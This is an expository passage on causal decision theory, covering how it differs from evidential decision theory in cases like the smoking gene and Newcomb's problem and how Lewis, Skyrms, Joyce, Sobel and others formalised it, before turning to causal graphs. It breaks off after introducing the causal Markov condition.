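# Causal decision theory with uncertain world models, and its verdicts in predictor problems

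## Expected utility, causal and evidential

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should choose the act whose effects it expects to be best. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s to correct an older theory, evidential decision theory (EDT). On EDT, an act is also better if it is evidence of a good outcome, whether or not it helps cause that outcome. In most everyday choices, the same act is best on both theories. They can differ when an act is evidence about something it cannot affect, and the most disputed cases involve a predictor who has already forecast what the agent will do.

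Both theories use the same terms. An *act* is something the agent can choose to do. A *state* is a way the world might be that matters to how the act turns out, and an act and a state together make an *outcome*. *Credence* is the agent's degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 to 1, and *utility* is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The states must form a *partition*, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails". "It will rain" and "it will be windy" do not form a partition because both or neither could be true, so an average over them would count some possibilities twice and leave others out.

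The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cr}(S_i)\, U(A \wedge S_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{Cr}(S_i)$ is the agent's credence in state $S_i$, and $U(A \wedge S_i)$ is the utility of doing act $A$ in that state. Schwarz gives a simple case in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of a textbook on rational choice. A coin toss has determined whether a box contains £1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent may take the box or leave it. If each pound is worth one unit of utility, taking the box has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000 and leaving it has 0, so the agent should take the box.

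### States that depend on the act

The formula gives each state the same credence whichever act is being evaluated. This works for the coin, since taking the box doesn't affect the toss, but it leads to a bad decision in the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study.

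Schwarz puts utilities on the four outcomes:

| | Will pass | Will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, so it *dominates* studying. The formula gives the same result if the student assigns a single credence $p$ to passing. Studying comes to $9p - 8$ and not studying to $7p - 2$, which is larger by at least 4 whatever $p$ is. By this reasoning, even a student certain to fail without studying should not study.

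The mistake is to use the same $p$ for both rows. Suppose he is 90% confident of passing if he studies and only 20% confident if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so he should study. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, describe this as the step from Leonard Savage's framework, which gives each column of the table a single probability, to Richard Jeffrey's, which lets that probability vary with the row.

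That leaves the question of what "the probability of passing if he studies" means. On the evidential reading it is a conditional probability, the credence in a state given the act:

$$\mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A) = \frac{\mathrm{Cr}(S \wedge A)}{\mathrm{Cr}(A)}$$

EDT replaces the plain credence $\mathrm{Cr}(S)$ with the credence in $S$ conditional on the agent's doing $A$. CDT instead uses the credence that $S$ would hold if the agent were to do $A$, which Schwarz writes as $\mathrm{Cr}(S /\!/ A)$. He illustrates the difference with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who adds this to everything else they believe, including that Hitler never used such weapons, will infer that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. Someone who asks what would have happened if Germany had acquired them will conclude that Hitler would probably have used them. EDT evaluates acts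 under the first kind of supposition and CDT under the second.

Another way to make the repair is to keep the original formula and restrict which states may head the columns. The student's states are logically independent of his acts, since he could study and fail or skip the work and pass, but that requirement is too weak. Evidential theorists require states that are *probabilistically* independent of the acts, so that learning which act the agent chose would not change the credences in those states. Causal theorists require states that are *causally* independent of the acts, so that the act has no influence on which state holds. "Will pass" fails both tests, because studying helps to produce a pass and is therefore evidence of one, so on both theories the student should study.

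But one event is often evidence for another that it does not influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, even though the first toss does not affect the second. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes the contrast in terms of a population. The evidential comparison is between the people who in fact smoke and those who do not, while the causal comparison is between a hypothetical situation in which everybody smokes and one in which nobody does. Any difference between smokers and non-smokers that smoking did not cause appears only in the first comparison.

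EDT has attractions. It needs only credences and utilities, and no notion of causation, which many philosophers have regarded with suspicion. Bertrand Russell wanted the word "cause" removed from philosophy altogether. EDT also fits Jeffrey's account of desirability, on which an act's evidential expected utility is its desirability. On that account, defenders of CDT have to say that a rational agent will sometimes choose the less desirable of two acts.

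### When the act is only a sign

The case that made many philosophers willing to say so is one in which a common cause produces both the act and a bad outcome. In the 1950s, when people were learning that smokers had far more cancer than non-smokers, tobacco companies suggested that a gene might cause both the desire to smoke and the disease. Suppose an agent is convinced of this. Schwarz gives it the following utilities:

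| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | −9 |
| Don't smoke | 0 | −10 |

Smoking adds 1 unit of utility whether or not the agent gets cancer, and cancer subtracts 10. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 if it smokes and 0.2 if it does not, because smoking would be evidence of the gene. EDT assigns smoking an expected utility of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so it recommends abstaining. CDT uses the same chance of cancer, $c$, for both acts, because abstaining avoids evidence of the gene but does not protect against cancer. Smoking then has an expected utility of $1 - 10c$ and abstaining $-10c$, so CDT recommends smoking, which is better by 1 whatever the value of $c$.

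Robert Nozick, the philosopher who started the modern debate, had a similar example, which he retold in 1974 as the guest contributor to Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards academic life. The man would somewhat prefer to be an academic, but he decides to play professional baseball because an athlete is less likely to be the son of S. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The identity of the man's father was settled long ago, so his choice of career cannot affect it.

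Evidential theorists have an answer, usually called the tickle defence. If the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice the desire and treat it as evidence of the gene. Its credence in cancer is then the same whether it smokes or not, so EDT also recommends smoking. This seems right for many realistic versions of the case, and it makes the smoking example weaker evidence against EDT than it first appears. But the defence only works if the agent can detect the common cause by introspection. If the gene influenced the choice in a way the agent could not observe, the gap between 0.8 and 0.2 would remain.

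### Newcomb's problem and other predictor problems

The physicist William Newcomb devised what is now called Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or take both (*two-boxing*). A reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

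| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing. Neal (2026) writes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus on which is right.

The two theories disagree for any predictor noticeably better than a coin toss. Let $r$ be the probability that the forecast is correct, the same for both choices, and let utility be proportional to money. One-boxing then has an evidential expected utility of $1{,}000{,}000\,r$, and two-boxing has $1{,}000\,r + 1{,}001{,}000\,(1 - r)$. The two are equal at $r = 0.5005$, and one-boxing has the higher value above that. Many readers of *Scientific American* worked out this figure when they wrote in about the puzzle in 1973.

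A *predictor problem* is a decision whose payoffs depend on an earlier prediction of the agent's choice. Neal sets out the conditions that make the Newcomb version a genuine test. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It examines the participant, makes its prediction and fills the boxes. The participant starts thinking about the choice only afterwards, and has ample time to do so. If the thinking came first, it could influence the prediction, and CDT would have to count that influence among the effects of deliberating one way or the other. The participant also knows how accurate the predictor is, cares only about the money from this one episode, and remains free in the ordinary sense to change its mind.

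Neal also requires that nothing the participant knows while deliberating, including any inclination it notices in itself, should change its credence that the prediction matches its eventual choice. An agent that feels drawn to one box therefore still regards two-boxing as strong evidence of an empty box. This matters for the tickle defence because, where the condition holds, introspection cannot make the evidential and causal probabilities equal the way it could for the smoker.

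*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem "Newcomblike" if an act is evidence about the world beyond its causal effect. This family includes predictor problems, but also the smoking gene case, which has no predictor, and a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike. In Schwarz's version of the dilemma, two suspects sit in separate cells. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Suppose one suspect cares only about the length of their own sentence and is 80% confident that the other will decide the same way. EDT then recommends silence, with an expected 2.4 years in prison against 4 for confessing. CDT recommends confessing, which saves three years if the partner confesses and one year if the partner does not.

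Disagreement is strongest over problems that involve a predictor. Sjölander regards the smoking case as relatively uncontroversial, and notes that the problems on which EDT and CDT diverge typically involve a highly accurate prediction of the agent's act. These problems are the hardest for CDT, because an agent who follows it can foresee that the predictor will have taken that into account.

### Where causal decision theory came from

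Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 as a conflict between the principles of dominance and maximizing expected utility. Robert Stalnaker gave the first causal formula in a letter of 21 May 1972, later published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. The formula makes the two principles agree by weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do this, that would happen". When an act is evidence for a good state but does nothing to promote it, Stalnaker wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for the act. Gibbard and Harper (1976), *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a discussion paper published in 1978, developed the idea and distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness in getting what the agent wants. Jordan Howard Sobel produced his own version in 1978. Brian Skyrms in 1980 and David Lewis in 1981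 dropped the conditionals and instead averaged over hypotheses about matters outside the agent's control. In Lewis's version, these hypotheses concern how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. Lewis complained that the older, evidential theory commended "an irrational policy of managing the news". James Joyce's 1999 book supplied a general representation theorem, a proof that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. Lewis thought the causal theorists differed mostly in emphasis and formulation. Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls arguing in 1982 that this attitude was too ecumenical.

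### Not knowing what an act would cause

In the smoking case, the agent is sure that smoking does not cause cancer, and in Newcomb's problem, the agent is sure that its choice cannot change what is in the box. Agents rarely know this much about what causes what. Stalnaker had already noticed this in a 1972 letter, which describes a man who gives equal credence to two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer. In one, smoking causes cancer, and in the other, a genetic disposition causes both.

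With the utilities above, smoking is better by 1 if the genetic explanation is true, but worse by 5 if smoking itself raises the chance of cancer from 0.2 to 0.8. For someone unsure which is true, Schmidtz and Wright suggest redrawing the table with the columns "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking does not cause cancer". The person's choice has no influence on which column is true, so the columns are legitimate by the causal theorist's standard, and neither act dominates. What he should do depends on how much credence each column deserves and how well each act would do if that column were true. He may have to decide before he can find out which is true. Someone facing a predictor can be similarly unsure whether the choice has some influence on what the predictor did.

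## World models as hypotheses about what each act would bring about

The smoker in the earlier example does not know whether smoking causes cancer or merely shares a genetic cause with it. Smoking is worse than abstaining by 5 on the first hypothesis and better by 1 on the second. If the smoker's credence in the first is $p$, smoking is better on average by $(1 - p) - 5p$, which is positive only when $p$ is below 1/6. So a smoker who thinks smoking is probably harmless still has good reason to quit if $p$ is above 1/6.

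David Lewis made a general rule of this reasoning. His world models are *dependency hypotheses*. Each one is a proposition that states, in full detail, how the agent's present acts would affect what it cares about and where they would make no difference. For every available act, it settles what would result, or with what chance. Exactly one dependency hypothesis is true at each possible world, so together they form a partition. The agent usually does not know which is true and spreads its credence over several. Lewis's rule averages over them:

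$$EU(A) = \sum_K \mathrm{Cr}(K)\, V(A \wedge K)$$

Here $V(A \wedge K)$ is the value of doing $A$ if $K$ is true. The value of any proposition $X$ is the average utility of the possible worlds in which $X$ holds, each weighted by the agent's credence in that world given $X$:

$$V(X) = \sum_w \mathrm{Cr}(w \mid X)\, U(w)$$

EDT ranks acts by $V(A)$ itself, and the laws of probability allow us to write this as a sum over the same hypotheses:

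$$V(A) = \sum_K \mathrm{Cr}(K \mid A)\, V(A \wedge K)$$

The two sums differ only in their weights. CDT uses the agent's credence in $K$, and EDT uses the agent's credence in $K$ given the act. If the act is no evidence about which hypothesis is true, the weights are equal, so the sums are equal too.

Suppose a student values passing an exam at 10 and the effort of studying at −2. On $K_1$, studying raises his chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9. On $K_2$, his chance is 0.6 whether he studies or not.

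| | $K_1$: studying helps | $K_2$: studying makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 |
| Don't study | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

If his credence in $K_1$ is $p$, studying has an expected utility of $7p + 4(1 - p) = 4 + 3p$ and not studying has $3p + 6(1 - p) = 6 - 3p$. Both equal 5 at $p = 1/3$, and he should study if $p$ is higher. The threshold is below one half because studying gains him 4 if it works and loses him only 2 if it does not. EDT gives the same advice if his decision to study would be no evidence about whether studying works.

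*A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1986) gives figures for a case in which the act carries information about which hypothesis is true. An agent values the pleasure of a cigarette at 2 and cancer at −1,000, and believes that a gene promotes both smoking and cancer. The two hypotheses are that the agent has the gene and that the agent lacks it.

| | Has the gene | Does not have the gene |
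|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −843 | −153 |
| Refrain | −845 | −155 |

Both theories use these four values. CDT gives the gene the same weight in each row, so smoking is better by about 2 whatever that weight is. EDT gives it a weight of about 0.85 for smoking and 0.15 for refraining, so smoking has a value of −738 and refraining has a value of −260.

An agent may also be unsure which causal story is true. Armendt advises listing the possible stories, working out which factors would matter in each, and treating each story combined with each of its factors as a separate hypothesis. Armendt's own list of stories about smoking includes one in which aliens run cancer experiments on smokers from afar. A smoker using this method might consider the hypotheses "the gene causes both, and I have it", "the gene causes both, and I don't have it" and "smoking causes cancer".

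These hypotheses need not describe everything. In a 1982 letter that Rabinowicz later published, Lewis compared hypotheses about how everything depends on the agent's acts with hypotheses about how only the things the agent cares about depend on them. He argued that an act has the same expected utility whichever kind is used, because the extra detail doesn't affect anything the agent cares about. Even the limited hypotheses are far more detailed than a real agent could write down, which is why coarser models matter in practice.

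### Can the agent influence which hypothesis is true?

Lewis's rule gives a hypothesis the same weight whichever act the agent is evaluating. That would repeat the lazy student's mistake if the agent's choice could affect which hypothesis is true, but Lewis held that it cannot. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, quotes Lewis as saying of the agent that dependency hypotheses "specify his influence over other things, but over them he has no influence".

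The argument for this is a reductio. Suppose the student would make $K_1$ true by studying and $K_2$ true by not studying. Then his chance of passing would be 0.9 if he studied and 0.6 if he did not. This fully describes how passing depends on studying, so it is a third hypothesis, $K_3$, which is true whether or not he studies. $K_1$ and $K_2$ are therefore both false, and the student's apparent influence over the hypotheses is just ordinary influence over passing.

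The argument works only if the hypotheses are complete. "Studying helps me" is not complete if the student can also sign up for a course in study skills, since the course might change whether studying helps. A complete hypothesis would state his chance of passing with the course and without it. If an agent's models leave out a way the agent can affect the world, it may treat something it controls as fixed.

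Lewis's formula also requires every hypothesis to be compatible with every act. $V(A \wedge K)$ is an average over worlds in which the agent does $A$ and $K$ is true, so it is undefined if the agent's credence in $A \wedge K$ is zero. An agent who is certain that Newcomb's predictor is right gives zero credence to taking both boxes and finding $1,000,000, which leaves the expected utility of two-boxing undefined. Lewis replied that a rational agent is never so certain, and that a very small credence is enough for the formula to work. This reply is reasonable if the predictor is merely excellent. It is less convincing for deterministic laws, which together with the past may rule out an act completely.

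An evidential theorist can accept all of this. Using EDT's weights $\mathrm{Cr}(K \mid A)$ requires only that the act be evidence about $K$, not that it influence $K$. Lewis's argument shows that fixed weights are right if we count only what the agent can influence, but it does not show that a rational agent should count only that.

### How much a world model has to settle

Other causal theorists wrote the rule differently. Gallow orders their versions by how much they assume to be settled about what would happen if the agent did each act. Robert Stalnaker, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper after him, assumed the most. In their formula, $A \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O$ is the *counterfactual* "if the agent were to do $A$, outcome $O$ would result":

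$$EU(A) = \sum_O \mathrm{Cr}(A \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O)\, U(O)$$

Sentences of this form have more than one reading. Suppose someone facing a perfect predictor takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Gallow notes that many people can hear two remarks as true. One is that if the person had taken one box, the predictor would have forecast that, and the person would have got $1,000,000. The other is that if the person had taken one box, the predictor would still have forecast two, and the person would have got nothing. The first remark relies on reasoning back from the choice to what must have led up to it, which philosophers call *backtracking*. CDT needs the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences. On the first reading, the formula would recommend one-boxing.

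The formula also assumes that each act has some outcome that would result from it. Gallow's counterexample is a ticket that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose the seller will toss the coin only if the agent buys the ticket, and the agent declines. There may be no fact about how the coin would have landed. In that case "if I bought the ticket, I would lose $99" and "if I bought the ticket, I would lose $100" are both false. An agent who knows this has zero credence in each, so buying has an expected utility of 0, the same as declining. The formula therefore permits a purchase that is sure to lose at least $99.

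Lewis avoided this problem by having his hypotheses specify chances instead of outcomes. He took each dependency hypothesis to be a set of counterfactuals, one for each act, about the chances the act would produce, such as "if I bought the ticket, the chance of heads would be 1/2". If a dollar is worth one unit of utility, the ticket's expected utility is then 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, so the agent should decline. The student's $K_1$ likewise consists of "if I studied, my chance of passing would be 0.9" and "if I did not study, my chance would be 0.3".

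Brian Skyrms wanted to do without counterfactuals as far as possible, because he thought them ambiguous. His hypotheses describe the factors that are outside the agent's influence at the time of the decision and that affect how its acts turn out. In Newcomb's problem, these are "the opaque box is empty" and "the opaque box contains $1,000,000". If the $C_j$ are the possible results that the agent may influence, his formula is

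$$EU(A) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cr}(K_i) \sum_j \mathrm{Cr}(C_j \mid K_i \wedge A)\, U(C_j \wedge K_i \wedge A)$$

The inner sum is the expected value of the act given one set of outside factors, and the outer sum averages over the sets. The inner sum expands Lewis's $V(A \wedge K)$, so the two rules differ only in how they describe $K$.

An agent may be able to influence a combination of things without influencing any of them separately, so finding the outside factors takes some care. In Gallow's example from quantum mechanics, an agent chooses how to prepare two photons before they reach a polarising filter. Each photon has a 1/2 chance of getting through on either preparation, so the agent has no influence over whether the first gets through, or over whether the second does. But the chance that both get through is 0.41 if the agent prepares them with matching polarisations, and 0.09 if it prepares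 them with opposite ones. The agent would therefore be wrong to include "both photons get through" among the outside factors on the ground that it controls neither photon.

Ellery Eells objected that a useful theory cannot expect agents to draw distinctions as subtle as those Skyrms's rule requires. To use the rule, an agent has to know which things are outside its influence and which of those are causally relevant. Armendt replied with a representation theorem for Skyrms's version of causal decision theory, which gives conditions on the agent's own preferences that are sufficient for a partition to be suitable. This answers the charge that nothing general can be said about which partitions are suitable. It does not help an agent whose beliefs about its own influence are false, because the conditions concern the agent's attitudes and not the world.

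James Joyce doubted that even the chances are always settled. In an example that Gallow quotes, he supposes that someone had one more child than they ever actually have, and asks what the chance would be of her becoming a dentist. He answers that there is no such chance, because nothing in the actual facts makes any figure reasonable.

Joyce and Jordan Howard Sobel used a method called *imaging*, which does not need such chances. Conditioning on an act discards every world in which the agent does something else, and scales up the credences of the remaining worlds in proportion. Imaging moves the credence of each discarded world to the nearest worlds in which the agent does the act. For each world $w$ and act $A$, an imaging function supplies a probability distribution $w^A$ over worlds in which the agent does $A$. The probability of $X$ imaged on $A$, and the act's expected utility, are

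$$\mathrm{Cr}^A(X) = \sum_w \mathrm{Cr}(w)\, w^A(X) \qquad\qquad EU(A) = \sum_w \mathrm{Cr}^A(w)\, U(w)$$

Take a Newcomb predictor who is right 90% of the time, and an agent who thinks itself equally likely to choose either way. There are four kinds of world:

| | Credence | Conditional on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, box full | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One-box, box empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
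| Two-box, box full | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box, box empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging on one-boxing moves the 0.05 probability of "two-box, box full" to "one-box, box full", and the 0.45 probability of "two-box, box empty" to "one-box, box empty". The probability of a full box therefore stays at 0.5. One-boxing has an expected utility of 500,000, and two-boxing has 501,000.

This result depends on treating worlds with the same box contents as near each other. If worlds were instead near each other when the predictor was right in both or wrong in both, the 0.45 would move from "two-box, box empty" to "one-box, box full", and imaging would agree with EDT. The causal information is in the choice of imaging function, as it was in the choice of hypotheses for Lewis and Skyrms. Sobel included causal information by definition. According to Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Sobel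 used a special conditional that is true in just two cases: its consequent is already true and would remain true if the agent did the act, or its consequent is false but would become true as a causal consequence of the act.

The dentist case also shows a limit of imaging. Joyce required the imaged probability of a result to be at least its expected chance, and at most one minus the expected chance of its not happening. If neither the result nor its not happening has a chance, these bounds are 0 and 1. The agent can still use some probability, but the facts about chance don't help determine which one.

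### Where the versions agree

Gallow collects the proofs that the versions are equivalent under suitable assumptions. Stalnaker's formula agrees with Lewis's if

- for every act there is an outcome that would result from it,
- each outcome consists of an act and a state, and settles everything the agent cares about, and
- Lewis's hypotheses are lists of which outcome each act would have.

The proof regroups a sum. The credence that $A$ would lead to $O$ is the total credence of the hypotheses on which $A$ leads to $O$. Stalnaker's formula adds up the credence-weighted utilities by outcome and Lewis's adds them up by hypothesis, so they reach the same total.

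Lewis's formula agrees with imaging under weaker assumptions. There must be a fact about what the chances would be if the agent did each act, and the imaging function must use those chances. The agent's credence in any result, given an act and a hypothesis, must also equal the chance the hypothesis assigns to that result. Lewis's and Skyrms's versions agree if this last condition holds for both sets of hypotheses and one set subdivides the hypotheses in the other.

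The condition fails for an agent with a hunch. Rabinowicz describes someone who is certain that an act would give some result a chance of 1/2, but who is more than 50% confident of the result if the act is done. Suppose the act is a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 12 on tails, and the agent's credence in heads, given that it bets, is 0.7. Lewis's formula uses conditional credences inside $V(A \wedge K)$, so the bet is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 12 = 3.4. Sobel's formula uses the chances, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1. Lewis wrote back that his theory was not meant for such cases. He thought the hunch could be rational, since he regarded precognition as logically possible and thought that evidence might convince a rational agent of it, but he could not tell what a rational agent would then do.

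The credences in these formulas also change as the agent makes up its mind. On the usual logic of counterfactuals, if the agent does in fact do $A$, then "if I did $A$, $S$ would hold" is true exactly when $S$ is true. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Cr}(A \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S \mid A) = \mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A)$$

Once the agent has learned that it will do $A$, its credence in the counterfactual equals the conditional probability that EDT used from the start. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, presents this as a problem for the debate between the two theories, because it threatens the distinction between their probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, this doesn't change CDT's advice. An agent who has become sure of one-boxing raises its credence in a full box from 0.5 to 0.9. One-boxing is then worth 900,000 and two-boxing 901,000, so two-boxing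 is still better. But when the best act depends on which hypothesis is true, CDT's advice can change as the agent comes to expect one of its acts.

### Changing the states

The student who ignored the effect of studying chose the wrong states, and Lewis's formula can go wrong in the same way if $K$ stands for anything other than dependency hypotheses. Suppose a student is sure that studying would raise his chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9. Passing is worth 10 to him and failing is worth 0, whether or not he studies. If the states are "will pass" and "will fail", and his credence in passing is 0.6, both acts get a value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, although studying would triple his chance of passing.

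The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Lewis with the general point. If every world in a state has the same utility $u$, then $V(A \wedge S) = u$ for every act compatible with the state. The formula cannot distinguish between these acts, because the state already includes the effects the formula was supposed to evaluate.

In Newcomb's problem, a change of states can reverse the verdict. Instead of asking what the predictor forecast, let the states be that the forecast is right and that it is wrong:

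| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in this table. If the agent gives "right" a credence of 0.9, the expected payoff is 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, the same as in EDT. This calculation is wrong because the agent's choice affects whether the forecast is right. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, taking one box would make the forecast right and taking both would make it wrong.

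A formula is *partition invariant* if it gives each act the same expected utility however we divide up the states. EDT's formula has this property:

$$V(A) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cr}(S_i \mid A)\, V(A \wedge S_i)$$

for any partition. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that every reasonable theory of choice needs it. Savage's formula, with its single probability for each state, is sure to be correct only if the states are so detailed that state and act together resolve everything the agent cares about. Joyce calls such decisions "grand world" decisions and points out that people in real life face "small world" ones, with rough states such as passing and failing.

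His own causal formula keeps the structure of EDT's and puts imaged probabilities in place of conditional ones:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cr}^A(S_i)\, U^A(S_i), \qquad U^A(S_i) = \sum_w \mathrm{Cr}^A(w \mid S_i)\, U(w)$$

For each world $w$ in $S_i$, $\mathrm{Cr}^A(S_i)$ times $\mathrm{Cr}^A(w \mid S_i)$ is $\mathrm{Cr}^A(w)$, so the states cancel out, leaving the sum over worlds that defined expected utility by imaging. The student can therefore use "will pass" and "will fail" as states after all. The imaged probability of passing is 0.9 for studying and 0.3 for not studying, which gives expected utilities of 9 and 3. In the Newcomb table, the probability that the forecast is right, imaged on one-boxing, is the agent's credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing. If that credence is 0.5, the expected utilities are again 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing.

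Sobel proved a theorem that keeps the plain credences and changes the utilities instead:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cr}(S_i)\, U(A \text{ given } S_i)$$

Here $U(A \text{ given } S_i)$ is the utility that $A$ would have, given that $S_i$ is in fact true. It can differ from the utility of $A$ and $S_i$ together. For the student, failing after studying is worth 0. But the worlds in which he is in fact going to fail include many in which he doesn't study, and in those worlds studying would give him a 0.9 chance of passing. The utility of studying, given that he is going to fail, is therefore well above 0. Paul Weirich, who also defends a formula of this kind, gives the example of someone who considers a bet that Jefferson City is the capital of Missouri, and asks how it would turn out given that the capital is St. Louis. They suppose the state as a possible fact about the actual world, but suppose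 the act by asking what it would lead to in that case.

Lewis and Skyrms put all the causal information into the states, so ordinary credences are enough for the weights. Sobel's and Joyce's versions are partition invariant, so they allow any states, but the agent then needs to know how the world would differ if it did each act before it can work out the weights or the utilities.

### Effects or counterfactuals

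All these formulas rest on what would happen if the agent did each act. *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (Hedden 2023) argues that this differs from what the act would cause, and that the correct theory is counterfactual, not causal. In one of its cases, an agent wants a window broken, and someone else's rock is already on its way to break it. If the agent also throws a rock, which takes some effort, that rock will knock the other aside and break the window. The throw would cause the window to break, but the agent has no reason to throw because the window will break anyway.

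Every version of CDT correctly advises the agent not to throw. On the only relevant dependency hypothesis, the window breaks whether or not the agent throws, so throwing only adds effort. Hedden objects that this advice departs from CDT's guiding idea, that agents should do what is likely to cause good results. Céspedes, in *Overdetermination in Inuitive Causal Decision Theory*, likewise finds that no version of CDT uses the most intuitive concept of causation.

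Gallow replies that there are two causal relations. One holds between particular events, as when a throw causes a breaking. This relation matters for responsibility, so an agent who threw the rock would owe the owner a new window. The other is influence, which holds when *whether* one thing happens makes a difference to *whether* another does. The agent has no influence over whether the window breaks, and Gallow argues that CDT was always about influence, though he concedes that Lewis and Skyrms sometimes wrote as if they meant the first relation. The slogan that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects is therefore only approximately right, and it fails in the window case.

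Hedden's second objection concerns acts that the agent values for their own sake. Suppose someone would like to go for a walk before dinner and would also like cake instead of jelly for dessert, which the cook has already made. Going for a walk does not cause itself, so a theory that counted only effects would ignore the pleasure of walking. Gallow answers with Lewis's formula. Suppose walking and cake each add 2 to utility, and the agent thinks cake and jelly are equally likely. Walking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and staying in has 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The formula includes the pleasure of walking because it evaluates the act together with the hypothesis, not just the effects.

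The third objection involves bets about deterministic laws, where the dispute depends on what would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. Gallow argues that Hedden's theory also gives the same advice as CDT here, provided both use the same interpretation of the counterfactuals.

Gallow's argument is stronger on these cases, since Hedden's preferred formula is the one that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper originally proposed. Gallow explains the name by saying that Lewis and Joyce wanted to include theorists who analysed causal influence without counterfactuals. One substantive difference remains, over cases where there is no fact about which outcome an act would have. Hedden doubts that there is a fact about the chances in those cases either, and would use imaging instead of Lewis's hypotheses. Lewis had the same worry but accepted, "not without misgivings", that the chances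 are always settled.

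## World models as causal graphs and structural equations

Causal graphs are world models that cover only a few variables, so an agent can write them out, unlike Lewis's dependency hypotheses. A *variable* is anything that can take different values, such as whether someone smokes. A *causal graph* is a diagram in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first is a direct cause of the second. The arrows never form a loop. The *parents* of a variable X are the variables with arrows into X, and its *descendants* are the variables that can be reached from X by following the arrows.

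A graph shows what affects what, but not how. *Structural equations* add this by giving each variable's value from the values of its parents. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, illustrates them with a firing squad, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If a court orders an execution, the captain signals. Each of two riflemen fires if and only if the captain signals, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Let U, C, X, Y and D stand for the order, the signal, the two shots and the death, each with the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not:

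$$C = U \qquad X = C \qquad Y = C \qquad D = \max(X, Y)$$

The causes of U lie outside the model, so U has no equation. Variables like U are called *exogenous*, and variables with equations are called *endogenous*. Once U has a value, the equations determine the values of all the other variables. An agent who is unsure of U's value can assign probabilities to its possible values, and the equations then determine the probabilities for each of the other variables.

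The equations also show what would happen if something outside the system set a variable. Suppose the first rifleman fires on his own initiative. This is an *intervention*, which Pearl writes as do(X = 1). It replaces the equation X = C with X = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. If the court gave no order, the captain still does not signal and the second rifleman does not fire, but the prisoner dies. Someone who saw the first rifleman fire and had no reason to suspect an intervention would infer that the court had given the order.

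### The causal Markov condition

The *causal Markov condition* connects a graph with probabilities. It requires each variable to be independent of everything except its descendants, given the values of its parents.

Take the graph in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer:

$$\text{Smoking} \leftarrow \text{Gene} \rightarrow \text{Cancer}$$

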